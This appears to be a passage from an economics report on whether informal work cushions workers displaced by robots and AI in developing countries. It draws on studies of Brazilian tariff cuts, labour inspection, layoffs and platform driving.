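
| Price elasticity of demand | Units sold after the price cut | Workers needed |
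|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,111 | 89 |
| 2.1 | 1,248 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,372 | 110 |

An elasticity of 3 means sales rise by about 3% for each 1% fall in price. Serrano argues that demand is more responsive to price in industrialising countries because robots there are mostly in export industries that compete with producers worldwide. A Mexican parts maker that becomes slightly cheaper can win orders from a foreign rival, whereas a firm that already supplies most of its home market has fewer customers left to win. Arias and colleagues also attribute the job gains in Southeast Asia to increased production for export.

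Such gains depend on foreign demand, which other countries' robots can reduce. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler examined how automation in the United States affects Mexico through trade, the same channel as in the Colombian study. Serrano notes that their study and a similar one by Faber also estimated the effects of Mexico's own robots, using industry averages for 1990 to 2015, with results ranging from no effect to a negative one.

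Firms without robots may also lose jobs. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, studied Chinese prefectures during a slowdown in exports. For a slowdown of average size, employment was about 0.16 percentage points higher in a prefecture with many new robots than in one with few. The robots seem to have saved some jobs that firms would have cut as orders fell. They would have looked harmful if employment had been compared with years of strong exports instead.

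The results may also depend on the period studied. Arias and colleagues put more than 30 estimates from around the world on a common scale. Most of the negative results for rich countries came from the years up to about 2007, while studies of more recent years mainly found gains. This might mean that the effects of robots improve as firms learn to use them, but the later studies also cover different countries and use different methods.

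A region can also gain while some of its workers lose. In *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026) used data from 2014 to 2022 and found that people in provinces with more exposure to imported robots had higher incomes, while people in routine occupations had lower ones. These associations may have other causes, but they fit the Southeast Asian results, in which graduates gained while low-skilled workers lost formal jobs. A study that measures only total formal employment in an area could show no loss even if many assembly workers had moved into informal jobs, as long as enough engineers and technicians had found formal ones.

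AI may displace different workers than robots did. In 2025, Arias and colleagues thought it was too early to estimate AI's effect on jobs in East Asia. Women and more educated people are most exposed to AI there, whereas robots mainly displaced people in routine manual jobs. In Latin America, the workers who moved from formal to informal jobs when robots arrived were those who had finished secondary school. Many office clerks have similar schooling, so they may also turn to informal work, but the robot studies don't show how many customers they would find.

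## What trade shocks, recessions and the pandemic show

None of the robot studies compares places where people can easily enter informal work with places where they can't, and most cover little more than a decade. Import competition is the closest well-studied parallel to automation, and economists have examined it for longer and in more detail.

When a government cuts the tariff on clothes, cheap imports arrive and local factories need fewer workers, much as they might after buying machines. In both cases, the losses begin in formal factory jobs and are much larger in some towns than in others, so economists can compare the towns. Brambilla and colleagues cite studies of trade shocks like this as support for the view that informal employment is a buffer against automation.

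Import competition is an imperfect parallel to automation because it may take away a factory's customers and close it, and then the managers and cleaners lose their jobs along with the machinists. A factory that automates stays open and may sell more.

### Brazil's tariff cuts, ten and twenty years on

Brazil cut its average tariff from 30.5% to 12.8% between 1990 and 1995. Tariffs on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points, while those on farm products hardly changed. *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) used this difference to compare 405 regions in the 1991, 2000 and 2010 censuses.

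A region's tariff cut, like its robot exposure, is an average across its industries, weighted by their initial employment. The government cut the highest tariffs most, and the pattern of high and low tariffs dated from 1957, so the cuts probably had little to do with how well each industry was doing in 1990.

By 2000, the share of people aged 18 to 64 without work had risen by 3.0 points more in a region with a 10-point larger cut. The share in informal work had also risen more there, but by a somewhat smaller margin. By 2010, the difference in the share without work had almost disappeared, but the larger cut had increased the share in informal work by 5.3 points.

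Formal jobs did not come back in the harder-hit regions. Employment records show that people who had worked there spent less and less time in formal jobs over the following 15 years, and few of them moved elsewhere. The losses also affected service workers, because many of them would later have taken factory jobs that no longer existed.

Informal work did absorb people, but slowly. Many in these regions seem to have spent years without work, although the usual argument for the buffer is that poor people cannot afford to. The figures for people without work include those who were not looking for any, and some of them may have lived on a relative's income. An earlier study by Menezes-Filho and Muendler followed individual factory workers from one year to the next. It found more of them out of work after tariff cuts, but no clear increase in moves to informal jobs. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak point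 out that the two results are compatible if displaced workers typically spent more than a year without a job.

The increase in informal work up to 2000 came from informal employees, and the longer-run increase came from self-employment. This suggests that people started working for themselves after failing to find an employer. The censuses do not follow individuals, so the people without work in 2000 may not be the same people who were self-employed in 2010. But the results are similar for people born in the same years, so a change in who was of working age does not explain them.

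Informal earnings fell at first, as expected when more people crowd into informal work, but by 2010 the difference between regions had largely gone. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that households with less money switched to the cheaper goods that informal businesses sell, but they had no data on what households bought and could not test this. If they are right, customers in these regions moved fairly readily from formal to informal goods, and the buffer model predicts the smallest loss from crowding when customers do so.

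### Where labour inspectors were close by

The Brazilian regions also differed in how easily employers could hire off the books. Labour inspectors drive to firms from local labour offices, so they visit distant firms less often. In *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade*, Ponczek and Ulyssea (2021) compared regions that faced similar tariff cuts but were different distances from a labour office, counting only offices that opened before the cuts began.

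This is close to the comparison that the robot studies lack. If informal work acts as a buffer, employment should fall more where inspectors make informal hiring riskier. The table shows the effects, by 2000, of a large local tariff cut (about 10%).

| Group and strength of inspection | Change in informality | Change in share without work |
|---|---|---|
| All workers, far from an office | +10 points | Almost none |
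| All workers, close to an office | +3 points | +3.9 points |
| Low-skilled workers, 0.9 inspections per 100 firms | +12.1 points | None |
| Low-skilled workers, 17.2 inspections per 100 firms | None | +10.3 points |

Distance might also reflect differences between remote places and towns other than inspection. The results held when Ponczek and Ulyssea controlled for distance to the state capital, earlier rates of informality, local government spending and inequality. Some unmeasured difference could still affect the results, but this is the most direct evidence that informal work prevents job losses.

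Regional differences in inspection may also explain part of the delay that Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found. Where inspection was weak, informal jobs had already made up for the employment losses by 2000. The national pattern averages these regions with others where fewer informal jobs were available.

However, some of the extra informality apparently came from employers who stayed in business by taking staff off the payroll, rather than from people who lost one job and found another. Formal employment fell more where inspection was weak, even though fewer registered plants closed there. The Latin American robot data could not rule out this possibility.

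The two studies differ on which workers the buffer helps. Ponczek and Ulyssea found that almost all the movement into informality was among low-skilled workers, with none among the high-skilled. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, who followed the regions for ten years longer, found similar effects at all levels of education. The difference matters for AI because it threatens office workers' jobs more than labourers'.

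### Other countries that cut tariffs

Informality also rose in Argentina, according to a study by Cruces, Porto and Viollaz that Brambilla and colleagues summarise. It rose in the short run within the industries that had lost protection, and in the long run in services and other work that does not compete with imports, as people moved there. In Brazil, by contrast, most of the new informal work was in tradable industries, such as farming and manufacturing, so most of these workers had not turned to street selling. In Chile, informality also rose when Chinese imports increased after 2001, and employment and pay fell for unskilled workers.

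South Africa is the clearest case of informal employment failing to absorb displaced workers. *Trade liberalization and local labor market adjustment in South Africa* (Erten, Leight and Tregenna, 2019) examines the tariff cuts of 1994 to 2004. In districts with larger cuts, both formal and informal employment in tradable industries fell. Displaced workers did not move into other industries or districts. They were more likely to give up looking for work or leave the labour force, and to receive government transfers.

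Their withdrawal may not have been temporary. *Long-run effects of trade liberalisation on local labour markets* (Bastos and Santos, 2022) followed South African municipalities from 1996 to 2011 and found that jobs and income per person grew more slowly where tariffs had fallen more. The effect on local earnings was stronger in the long run.

South Africa had very high unemployment when the cuts began. If informal work had been open to anyone who wanted it, many of the unemployed would presumably have been doing it already. High unemployment before a shock may therefore signal that informal work will not absorb displaced workers. The transfers could also have made it easier to stop working, though they may just have gone to people who had no other income.

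Botswana is in a customs union with South Africa, so its tariffs fell when South Africa's did. *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Adjustment in Botswana* reports that self-employment and work for informal firms increased, with mixed evidence on unemployment. Hours of work also fell, a loss that a count of employed people would not show.

### Cheaper inputs in Mexico

Lower tariffs can also move people out of informal work, as happened in Mexico. The studies of Brazil covered tariff cuts on goods that local factories made, while Bas and Bombarda studied cuts on what Mexican factories bought, such as parts and materials from the United States. These tariffs fell from over 14% to under 1.7% between 1993 and 2001, and Mexico's imports of American inputs grew sevenfold.

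Formal firms gained most because they had better access to foreign inputs. Their costs fell, they could sell more, and they hired people who had been working informally. VoxDev reports that the 3.5-point rise in a worker's chance of having a formal job did not depend on the export factories near the US border and remained after the economists accounted for tariffs on competing imports and Mexico's access to the American market. The data cover only wage workers in manufacturing, so they leave out the self-employed and service workers.

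AI could affect employment in either of these ways. A Mexican insurer that buys a foreign AI system to process claims gets a cheaper input, and may grow and hire. But if its customers start buying policies from a foreign company that uses AI, the insurer faces a competitor, as Brazil's clothing factories did. The parallel with Mexico also depends on the input helping workers. A factory that buys zip fasteners still needs people to sew the trousers, but a claims system may do most of a clerk's job.

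### Unemployment and income in a downturn

Comparisons between regions cannot show what informality does for a whole country, so Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) built a model of the Brazilian economy in *Trade and Informality in the Presence of Labor Market Frictions and Regulations*. In the model, firms decide whether to register much as they do in Ulyssea's earlier study, but registered firms must also pay the minimum wage and the cost of dismissing staff. Workers have to search for jobs and may be unemployed, which the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues rules out.

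The economists then simulated a 1.5% or 3% fall in every firm's productivity, as might happen in a recession, under three policies: enforcement as it was in Brazil, stricter enforcement that makes informal firms with six or more workers unprofitable, and a complete ban on informal firms.

In the model, informal employment grew and unemployment did not rise when enforcement was left unchanged, but unemployment rose substantially under either of the tougher policies. These results support the view that informal employment acts as a buffer against unemployment, and they are consistent with what happened in the Brazilian regions.

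However, total wages and profits, adjusted for prices, fell most when enforcement was left unchanged. As workers moved into small, unproductive informal firms, average productivity fell by more than the original shock. Stricter enforcement drove some of the weakest firms out of business, and the surviving firms were more productive on average.

Before the shock, income was 5% lower under stricter enforcement than under the existing policy, but after productivity fell by 3%, it was 3% higher. Income therefore held up about 8% better under stricter enforcement (1.03 / 0.95 ≈ 1.08).

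In the model, a complete ban on informal employment raised unemployment from 18.3% to 32.6% even without a recession, because many small firms could not afford the minimum wage. When the economists also counted the hardship of being unemployed, a downturn did the most harm under the ban and the least under stricter enforcement. The model therefore gives some support to reducing informality, but little to abolishing it without changing other rules.

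These results come from long-run comparisons, so they do not show how people live during the months when firms are closing. In the model, all workers are identical and registered firms cannot hire off the books, although Ponczek and Ulyssea found that such hiring helped plants survive. *Trade and Domestic Distortions* (Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, is more cautious, finding that informality "can exacerbate" income losses in a downturn but still limits the rise in unemployment.

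Evidence from recessions supports the first half of this account. In Fernández and Meza's Mexican data, informal employment tended to rise when output was weak. But a national recession is a harder test than a local factory closure, because customers everywhere have less to spend. Informal sellers can still gain if people switch to cheaper options, such as street stalls instead of restaurants. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak cite research suggesting that Argentine consumers moved to lower-quality goods in the 2002 crisis. If people stop eating out altogether, stalls have fewer customers and more competitors.

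### The lockdowns of 2020

During the first months of the pandemic, informal jobs in much of Latin America disappeared earlier and faster than formal ones, reversing the usual pattern. Governments told people to stay at home, and informal work mostly takes place in streets, markets and other people's houses. A street cook, for example, could not work remotely and lost her passing customers.

Formal employees had more protection. Some could work from home, and firms would have had to pay severance to dismiss others. Several governments also paid firms to keep their staff, but this helped only registered workers.

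This made the standard statistics misleading. In a country with 45 formal and 55 informal workers, a lockdown that removes 5% of the formal jobs and 30% of the informal ones lowers the informality rate from 55% to about 47%. That looks like progress, although almost 19 of the 100 workers have lost their jobs. If they do not look for work, none of them counts as unemployed.

People who lost formal jobs could not turn to informal work either, because the same rules kept them at home. Informal work failed as a buffer because the shock hit informal jobs directly. Once governments relaxed the restrictions, informal jobs in the region generally returned sooner than formal ones, as one would expect if they are easy to start.

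### When the buffer works, and whether AI meets the conditions

Informal work seems to absorb displaced workers when local people can still afford to buy from them, newcomers can enter, and the shock has not also damaged informal work. Of these conditions, AI currently best meets the last, because it threatens formal workers more than informal ones, although it could replace some brokers and, later, drivers.

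Local demand is less certain. If cheaper AI raises national income, as it does in the main simulation by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, households will buy more informal goods. But many of the clerical jobs at risk are in cities, where office workers buy lunch from stalls and pay people to clean their homes. If many of these workers were laid off, there would be fewer customers on the same streets where they might try to start selling. The gains from AI could go to shareholders or foreign suppliers, who spend little locally.

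Entry into informal work depends on what kind of work people can do as well as on the rules. In Brazil, the strongest evidence that informal work had absorbed workers by 2000 comes from low-skilled workers in places that inspectors rarely visited. A laid-off bank clerk in São Paulo differs from them on both counts. She may have savings and skills that help her work for herself, for example by keeping accounts for small shops, but AI may be able to do that work too. If she turns to driving or deliveries instead, a platform may decide whether she can start.

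Informal work may also absorb displaced workers too slowly. Brazil cut its tariffs over five years and then kept them fairly stable, yet the harder-hit regions took more than a decade to recover employment through informal work. AI is still improving, so firms may displace more workers before the first group has found other work. Slow adoption in poorer countries would help by spreading the losses over a longer period, so that fewer newcomers compete for the same customers at once.

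## What displaced workers earn in informal jobs

A bank clerk who loses her job to software and starts selling cooked lunches counts as employed, whether she earns her old salary or a third of it. Job counts therefore don't measure how much of their income displaced workers keep. In Brazil's harder-hit regions, informal jobs eventually replaced lost formal ones, but families may still have been unable to pay the rent. The buffer model of Montes-Rojas and colleagues can't be used to estimate lost income either, because formal and informal work pay the same in it.

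### Stagnant wages instead of mass unemployment

In *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* (2018), Schlogl and Sumner argue that automation in developing countries will probably hold down wages rather than cause mass unemployment. They divide the economy into jobs that machines can easily do, such as lifting and drilling, and jobs that are hard to automate, such as creative face-to-face work.

Robots and software affect automatable jobs much as many new workers would. An employer who could install a packing machine has less reason to give packers a raise, so wages may stagnate before anyone buys the machine. Once the machine can pack boxes for less than the lowest wage a packer would accept, packers have to look for work that machines don't yet do, mostly in services. As more people move into those jobs, wages there come under pressure too, and a growing share of national income goes to the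 owners of the machines.

The argument adapts Lewis's model, in which wages start to rise once modern firms have hired all the surplus workers from the traditional sector. Schlogl and Sumner add a supply of "artificial labor" that never runs out, so this turning point never comes. As technology improves, machines take over some of the jobs that used to be hard to automate, and the workers in those jobs have to move again.

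Schlogl and Sumner also revive Karl Marx's idea that better machinery would keep pushing workers out of industry. Lewis had rejected it, arguing that investment had reduced the number of surplus workers. Schlogl and Sumner think recent technology makes Marx's claim harder to dismiss, although they expect lower pay rather than the widespread joblessness he described.

How far wages would fall depends on how many workers have to move. Schlogl and Sumner cite a 2016 World Bank estimate that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible to automation, but they acknowledge that low wages give employers less reason to automate. The Bank's 2026 figure of 4.5% covers only generative AI, but it suggests far fewer workers being displaced for now.

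The evidence on robots only partly fits Schlogl and Sumner's argument. In parts of Southeast Asia with more robots, hourly wages fell among people with primary schooling or less, but average wages rose. Caselli and Manning's proof also points towards higher average wages, though it concerns the long run, while Schlogl and Sumner write about the short to medium term.

### Pay and work after a layoff

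Studies that follow people after a layoff measure their losses more directly. Brazil has the best records, because registered firms must report all their employees to the government every year. Economists can see when someone leaves a formal job and when, if ever, she returns to one.

*Informal Labor and the Efficiency Cost of Social Programs* (Gerard and Gonzaga, 2016) combines these records with household surveys from six large metropolitan areas. It covers people laid off between 2005 and 2009 after more than two years in their jobs. Five months later, 77.6% had no formal job and 35.8% had no job of any kind, which suggests that about 42% were working informally. Many displaced workers in Brazil were therefore out of work for months rather than in worse-paid jobs, and the share without any job was similar to that in the United States.

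Of those who reported finding informal work in these months, 61% were employees and 33% were self-employed.

Formal hiring of these workers peaked just after their unemployment benefits ran out, but benefits were not the main reason they were slow to return to formal work. Among people who claimed benefits as soon as they could, 48.4% still had no formal job ten months after the layoff, and workers who did not qualify for benefits were even less likely to have one by then. Workers returned most slowly in the states with the most informal work. Formal jobs also tended not to last. On average, people in a random sample of those who held a formal job in 2000 spent only 62% of the next ten years in formal employment and lost 2.1 formal jobs.

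People who had just started an informal job earned about 45% less than formal employees earned in the month before a layoff. Their households' disposable income per person was only about 32% lower, because other members' earnings softened the loss. In households where the displaced worker had no job, disposable income was about 50% lower, not counting unemployment benefits. On these figures, informal work replaced a little over a third of the income that households would otherwise have lost.

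These are mostly comparisons between different people, but adjusting for sex, age, education, tenure and industry hardly changed the results. They also use pay from the first month in the new job, and a new business might earn more once it has regular customers.

*Post-Layoff Reemployment* (Pinho Neto, da Rocha and colleagues, 2026) examines longer-term losses by comparing people who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 2007 and 2014 with similar workers at firms that had no mass layoffs. All were aged 25 to 50 and had spent at least three years in their jobs. The table shows how far behind the laid-off workers were in the fifth year. The pay figures cover only those who had returned to formal jobs in private firms.

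| Group | Formal employment rate | Pay of those who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary or secondary education | About 14 points lower | 2.0% to 2.6% lower |
| Higher education | About 21 points lower | 8.1% lower |
| Up to 5 years with the firm | 12.8 points lower | 1.6% lower |
| More than 15 years with the firm | 26.1 points lower | 14.4% lower |
| Directors and managers | 21.6 points lower | 10.7% lower |

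Education gave workers little protection. Graduates were slower than other workers to return to formal work and took a larger pay cut when they did, perhaps because few vacancies matched their qualifications. This is a bad sign for office workers whose jobs AI could do. However, the records leave out business owners, such as an accountant with her own registered firm, so some of the missing graduates may be doing well.

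Automation could also hurt workers more than an ordinary mass layoff does. Clerks laid off by one bank can apply to others, but if all the banks install the same software, there may be few clerical jobs left.

Younger workers mostly returned to formal employment eventually. In *Early-Career Job Displacement and the Gender Wage Gap*, Santos (2026) followed people who lost a job in a mass layoff at ages 16 to 30 for up to 15 years afterward. A year after the layoff, men were 30 percentage points less likely than similar workers to have a formal job, and women were 34 points less likely. By the tenth year, the gap had narrowed to about 3 points for both.

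In the first year, formal earnings fell by about 40% for men and 45% for women. Women later caught up, but men's losses began to grow again from about the seventh year. These long-run losses fell mainly on men who had spent more than three years outside formal employment. Santos suggests that employers take a long gap as a sign of lost skills. The records don't include informal jobs, so some of these men were probably working informally throughout. If so, formal employers gave them little credit for that experience.

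Studies of other countries also find large losses. *Job loss and earnings inequality* (Carranza, Prieto and Sehnbruch, 2025) found that wages in Chile fell by 42% in the first month after an involuntary job loss and had not fully recovered three years later. *Labor Market Scarring in a Developing Economy* (Arias Vazquez and Lederman) found long-lasting losses after plant closings in Mexico. Gerard and colleagues describe research from Mauritius in which displaced workers who moved into informal jobs or self-employment earned much less than before.

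The Chilean losses were largest among the lowest-paid tenth of workers, while the top 5% lost little or nothing. This is almost the reverse of the Brazilian pattern by education. Part of the difference may be because the Brazilian sample excludes people with less than three years in a job, who are often the worst paid. Brazil's minimum wage also limits how far the pay of low earners can fall if they return to formal work, so more of their loss may come from not finding a formal job.

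### Why raw pay gaps overstate the loss

Formal workers earn far more than informal workers on average, partly because the two groups differ in traits such as skill. Suppose skilled workers in a town earn 240 a week in formal jobs and 200 in informal ones, while unskilled workers earn 120 and 100. Anyone who moves from a formal job to an informal one loses about 17%. If 80% of formal workers are skilled but only 10% of informal workers are, average pay is 216 in formal jobs and 110 in informal ones. The raw gap is then 49%, nearly three times what any individual would lose.

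*Progress and stagnation in the livelihood of informal workers*, a long-term study of Indonesia, finds that people with weaker prospects are more likely to end up in the lowest tier of informal work. Almost half of those who started in that tier were still in it 8 to 19 years later. A displaced clerk with more schooling and experience in formal work may have a better chance of leaving it.

A similar problem affects estimates of how much job loss reduces wages. In *Plant Closings and the Labor Market Outcomes of Displaced Workers*, Arias Vazquez and Lederman (2023) first estimated that plant closings in Mexico reduced wages by 7.5%. Their estimate fell to 4.7% when they compared changes over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between workers.

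Differences between workers nevertheless don't explain the whole gap between formal and informal pay. Engbom, Gonzaga and colleagues (2022) found that in Brazil, identical workers earn significantly less in informal jobs and have less stable earnings. They conclude that informal work is imperfect insurance.

The loss that Gerard and Gonzaga measured also seems to be real. When they compared the same people over time, household income fell more than in the main estimates. One likely reason is that a displaced worker loses both her formal status and the pay she had gained through seniority and knowledge of one firm, and she may have to take the first job she finds. The average difference between formal and informal pay can therefore understate her loss, even though it overstates what an identical worker would lose by changing sector alone.

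How much workers lose also depends on what the formal job paid. *Transitions to and from formal employment and income dynamics*, an OECD paper on developing economies, finds that moving into formal work raises income mainly for the best-paid workers and seldom for the poorest. If the same pattern holds for leaving formal work, a badly paid cleaner might lose little cash by going informal, though she would lose her social insurance. The Chilean results suggest caution, because the lowest-paid workers there lost the most after losing their jobs.

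### Crowding when people are already short of work

In the buffer model, every informal worker is busy, so a newcomer always adds to output. In practice, vendors and barbers may spend much of the day waiting for customers. Suppose each of ten barbers could give 16 haircuts a day but has only eight customers. If an eleventh opens a shop and the 80 customers divide evenly, each barber has about 7.3. The town gets no more haircuts, and the newcomer's whole income comes from the other ten, who each lose 9% of theirs. In the earlier example of a 10% rise in informal employment, by contrast, customers bought more because prices fell.

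Surveys can easily miss this spare capacity, because a barber with few customers still says he is working. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, measured it with an experiment in 60 villages in the Indian state of Odisha. In some villages, they hired about 24% of the men who did casual wage work for jobs outside the village that lasted two to four weeks. In the others, they hired only one to five men. They then observed what happened to the village's employers and remaining workers.

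In the slack months, neither wages nor total employment in the village changed. Other men filled the missing men's jobs, and the employment rate of those who stayed rose by 5.4 percentage points, or 38%. At least a quarter of men's labour in those months had therefore been going unused in the wage market. In the busy months, wages rose by 5% and employment within the village fell by 22%. Employers would be expected to struggle in this way to replace the missing men if everyone who wanted wage work already had it.

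Some of this unused labour had looked like self-employment. In the slack months, self-employment fell by 24% among men who had signed up for the outside jobs, because those still in the village could now get the wage work they preferred. Owners of small farms worked 64% less on their own land. Unemployment, as measured by the usual survey questions, did not change, because many of these men had never been counted as unemployed.

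These results bear on the old dispute about whether people choose informal work. At least in slack months, about a quarter of the self-employment in this group was a fallback for men who couldn't find wage jobs. A displaced worker who started a similar business would be joining people who already had too little work.

Breza and colleagues took workers out of villages, whereas automation would push more people into informal work, so applying their results to displaced workers is an inference. If a village can lose a quarter of its casual workers without total employment changing, adding workers would probably not raise it either. The newcomers would mostly get days of work that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Employers could use them in busy months, so the same village might absorb newcomers at harvest time but not a few months later.

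India's public employment programme showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. It had no detectable effect on wages or private employment where many people were short of work. Where workers were scarcer, wages rose and farm employment fell by almost 20%.

Unlike village labourers, city vendors can cut prices or move to a busier street. But casual labour markets like those in Odisha are common in towns too, and NBER's *Unemployment in Informal Labor Markets in Developing Countries* suggests that many but not all of the lessons apply more widely.

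### Whether growing formal firms bring more customers

When existing sellers have spare capacity, newcomers threaten them more, but extra demand also helps them more. Barbers who are waiting for customers can serve more people immediately, without hiring anyone or raising prices. In the example, eight more customers a day would give each of the eleven barbers as much business as each of the original ten had.

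Automation may bring in those customers by making goods cheaper and raising incomes. Schlogl and Sumner cite Asian Development Bank estimates that, in 12 Asian economies between 2005 and 2015, new machinery and computer equipment removed about 101 million jobs a year, while higher demand for goods and services created about 134 million. These totals show that demand can grow enough to offset large job losses, but not whether displaced workers got the new jobs or what those jobs paid.

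A firm may also keep the workers whose tasks it automates. When Indonesia's toll roads switched to electronic payment, about 20,000 jobs were at risk. The state-owned operator, PT Jasa Marga, said it would move toll collectors to other posts, and by early 2018 there had been no reports of mass layoffs. The company was expanding, so it may have had other jobs to give them. It may also have feared strikes and a political backlash. A private firm might have been quicker to dismiss people.

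When firms do dismiss workers, informal sellers gain competitors and lose customers. Suppose a town has 30 formal and 70 informal workers, and all informal income comes originally from formal workers' pay. If three formal workers lose their jobs and start selling informally, the number of informal workers sharing that income rises from 70 to 73, while the number of formal workers supplying it falls from 30 to 27. Income per informal worker falls by about 14%. The extra sellers alone would have reduced it by about 4%.

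Informal incomes would hold steady only if each remaining formal worker spent about 16% more with informal sellers. Real towns also receive money from farm sales, pensions and relatives abroad, so the loss would usually be smaller. Still, informal earnings can fall even when a town's total output rises, if little of the gain reaches people who buy from informal sellers.

### Established sellers and families

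Established informal sellers who lose customers to a dismissed clerk get no severance pay or unemployment benefit. The clerk may have severance pay to invest in her business, like the laid-off workers in Jakarta who used theirs to buy motorbikes. However, Gerard and Naritomi, in *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, found that Brazilian workers who received a lump sum increased their spending by 35% at layoff, despite a long-term loss of 14%. Money spent in the first months isn't available later for a motorbike or a food cart. Spreading payments over several months might protect workers better, but it would leave them less money at the start to set up a business.

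Families may replace some of the lost income by having more members work, as Lin found among wives in China, so rising employment can be a sign of hardship. Women who lose their own jobs may stop working instead. In the Brazilian household survey that Santos used, about 80% of young men had found work nine months after becoming unemployed, compared with about 70% of young women. Men were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be working informally, and women roughly 10 points more likely to have left the labour force. Few of the young women said they had stopped looking because they had to care for someone, so childcare does not seem to explain the difference.

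Relatives in other households may also share the loss. Gerard and colleagues describe a study of young women in Ethiopia who had moved to a city for their first factory job and then lost it. Money from relatives replaced a sizeable part of their pay, so their spending fell less than that of displaced workers in Brazil. This left the relatives with less to spend. Such help would be harder to find if automation cut many families' incomes at once.

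Losing a formal job can cause harm beyond lost earnings. In Brazil, people who lose formal jobs become more likely to commit crimes, including domestic violence. They are also more likely to be hospitalized or die, and their children do worse at school. Informal work was widespread in Brazil but did not prevent these effects. Unemployment insurance reduced some of them.

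## What ride-hailing and delivery platforms have done to informal work

Someone who loses a formal job today can drive or deliver for an app instead of starting a stall or a repair shop. In Brazil, the number of people with app-based jobs grew from about 770,000 in 2015 to more than 2.1 million by mid-2025, according to central bank estimates in The Brazilian Report. They make up only about 2.1% of employed people. If automation displaced 3% of Brazil's workers, platforms would have to more than double their number of workers to absorb them all.

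IBGE, Brazil's statistical office, counted 1.7 million platform workers in the third quarter of 2024, about 335,000 more than in 2022. About 58% worked mainly through passenger transport apps. Counts elsewhere are much rougher. IDinsight's *Who Are Gig Workers?* gives estimates of Indonesia's whole gig workforce that range from 430,000 to 2.3 million. Even the highest is below one estimate of 3.1 million drivers for Gojek alone. Many people who sign up as drivers presumably seldom drive.

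### Where drivers and couriers come from

Many drivers held formal jobs before they joined an app. In 2015, two research groups surveyed 205 Indonesian motorcycle taxi drivers who worked for Gojek and GrabBike. Sabina Dewan and Ekkehard Ernst report in their IMF article that 51% of those who had been employed before came from the formal economy. The sample was so small that the true share could easily be seven points higher or lower, even if the researchers had picked the drivers at random. The apps were also new then and paid generous bonuses, which may have attracted people who would not join today.

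Much larger surveys now exist. In *Platform Work*, Adhvaryu, Atela and colleagues (2026) surveyed motorcycle drivers and couriers on one leading platform in each of three countries. They found the drivers through the companies' records. Many earlier researchers recruited them on the street, according to *Wheels of Work*, IDinsight's version of the same paper.

| | India | Indonesia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
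| Active drivers surveyed | 2,547 | 3,006 | 989 |
| Response rate | 18.3% | 45.1% | 14.4% |
| Work before joining | 45% in full-time formal jobs | 58% in full-time formal jobs | 27% already drivers |
| Share of earnings spent on operating costs | 33% | 38% | 57% |
| Former drivers who earn more since leaving | 51% | 57% | 30% |

The low response rates in India and Kenya could make the results inaccurate, because drivers who answer a long phone survey may differ from those who don't. Still, the Indonesian result is close to the 2015 result. IDinsight, the research organisation that ran the surveys, found that only 14% of the Indonesian drivers had come from informal jobs and about 11% had run their own businesses.

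These drivers are not typical Indonesian workers. About 69% have a high school diploma, compared with 32% of the workforce, and the platform operates mainly in cities. Formal jobs are more common among better-educated urban workers, so the 58% figure does not prove that platforms attract formal workers in particular.

It also doesn't show that the drivers had lost those jobs. When asked why they joined, half mentioned flexible hours, 38% mentioned needing extra income, and 30% mentioned having been laid off or having left their previous job. The last answer combines people who were laid off with people who quit, so the share who joined because they had lost a job must be below 30%, by an unknown amount.

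IDinsight's *The changing landscape of work* found that 57% of couriers in India joined platforms to meet household needs and 14% to earn more than before. Almost a quarter of the couriers were also students. *Women in the Platform Economy* (Adhvaryu, Adiputri and colleagues, 2026) found that women in India and Indonesia were more likely than men to have been unemployed before joining. But women make up only about 1% of drivers on these platforms, so their joining can have had little effect on unemployment.

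The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) surveyed about 13,000 Uber drivers in eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. Its report *From The Driver's Seat* (2026) describes the work as a buffer that people use during recessions, unemployment and personal crises. More than half of the drivers had completed tertiary education, which suggests that office workers displaced by AI might also turn to driving. However, nearly half said they would not switch to a salaried job with the same earnings, so for many driving is more than a stopgap. Uber took part in the survey, which covered only current drivers and so left out anyone who had tried driving and quit.

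### Leaving formal jobs for an app

Formal workers may also choose to leave their jobs for informal platform work. The World Bank (2024) wrote that platforms were leading some formal workers in East Asia to "embrace a new digital informality". The evidence comes mainly from Viet Nam. Arias and colleagues found that as platforms spread there, self-employment and small businesses expanded in service industries, while average employment fell in some formal firms. They concluded that many salaried workers had left blue-collar jobs for informal work on platforms.

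Data on firms can't show why those workers left. A taxi company's staff falls by one whether a driver quits to earn more on Grab or loses the job because Grab has taken the company's customers. The reason matters for the buffer because people who quit good jobs for better ones don't need a refuge, and they compete for passengers with people who do need one.

Platforms can also replace formal jobs directly. Plotkin (2026) linked Brazilian employment records to data from a large delivery platform and compared restaurants that joined it with similar ones that did not. Restaurants that joined cut one hour of their own staff's work for every hour they handed to the platform's couriers. The displaced staff lost little income because they found other formal jobs. Workers at competing restaurants that stayed off the platform lost more, since those restaurants were more likely to close.

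This is one of the few cases where records show what happened to people after a digital technology replaced their formal jobs. Most of them did not need informal work. But a restaurant worker can look for the same job at hundreds of other employers, which an office clerk may not be able to do once AI has spread through a whole industry.

### A refuge for a few months or for years

In India, couriers on the platform in the study had been there for about 13 months on average. The platform had roughly 500,000 active couriers. If each courier stayed for 13 months and the total held steady, a platform of that size would take on over 450,000 new people a year. Far more people can therefore work on a platform for short periods than are active at any one time.

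Across the three countries, about a third of drivers use the platform to add to their income in emergencies or when other work is slow. About a third of drivers who leave the platform rejoin later. Both figures support the idea that platform work is a safety net, although they cover any emergency, such as an illness in the family, not only the loss of a formal job.

Indonesian drivers are less likely to see the work as temporary, and 69% say they don't expect to leave. Those who do leave tend to be better educated, and 59% of former drivers have a full-time job. In India too, most former couriers return to full-time formal work.

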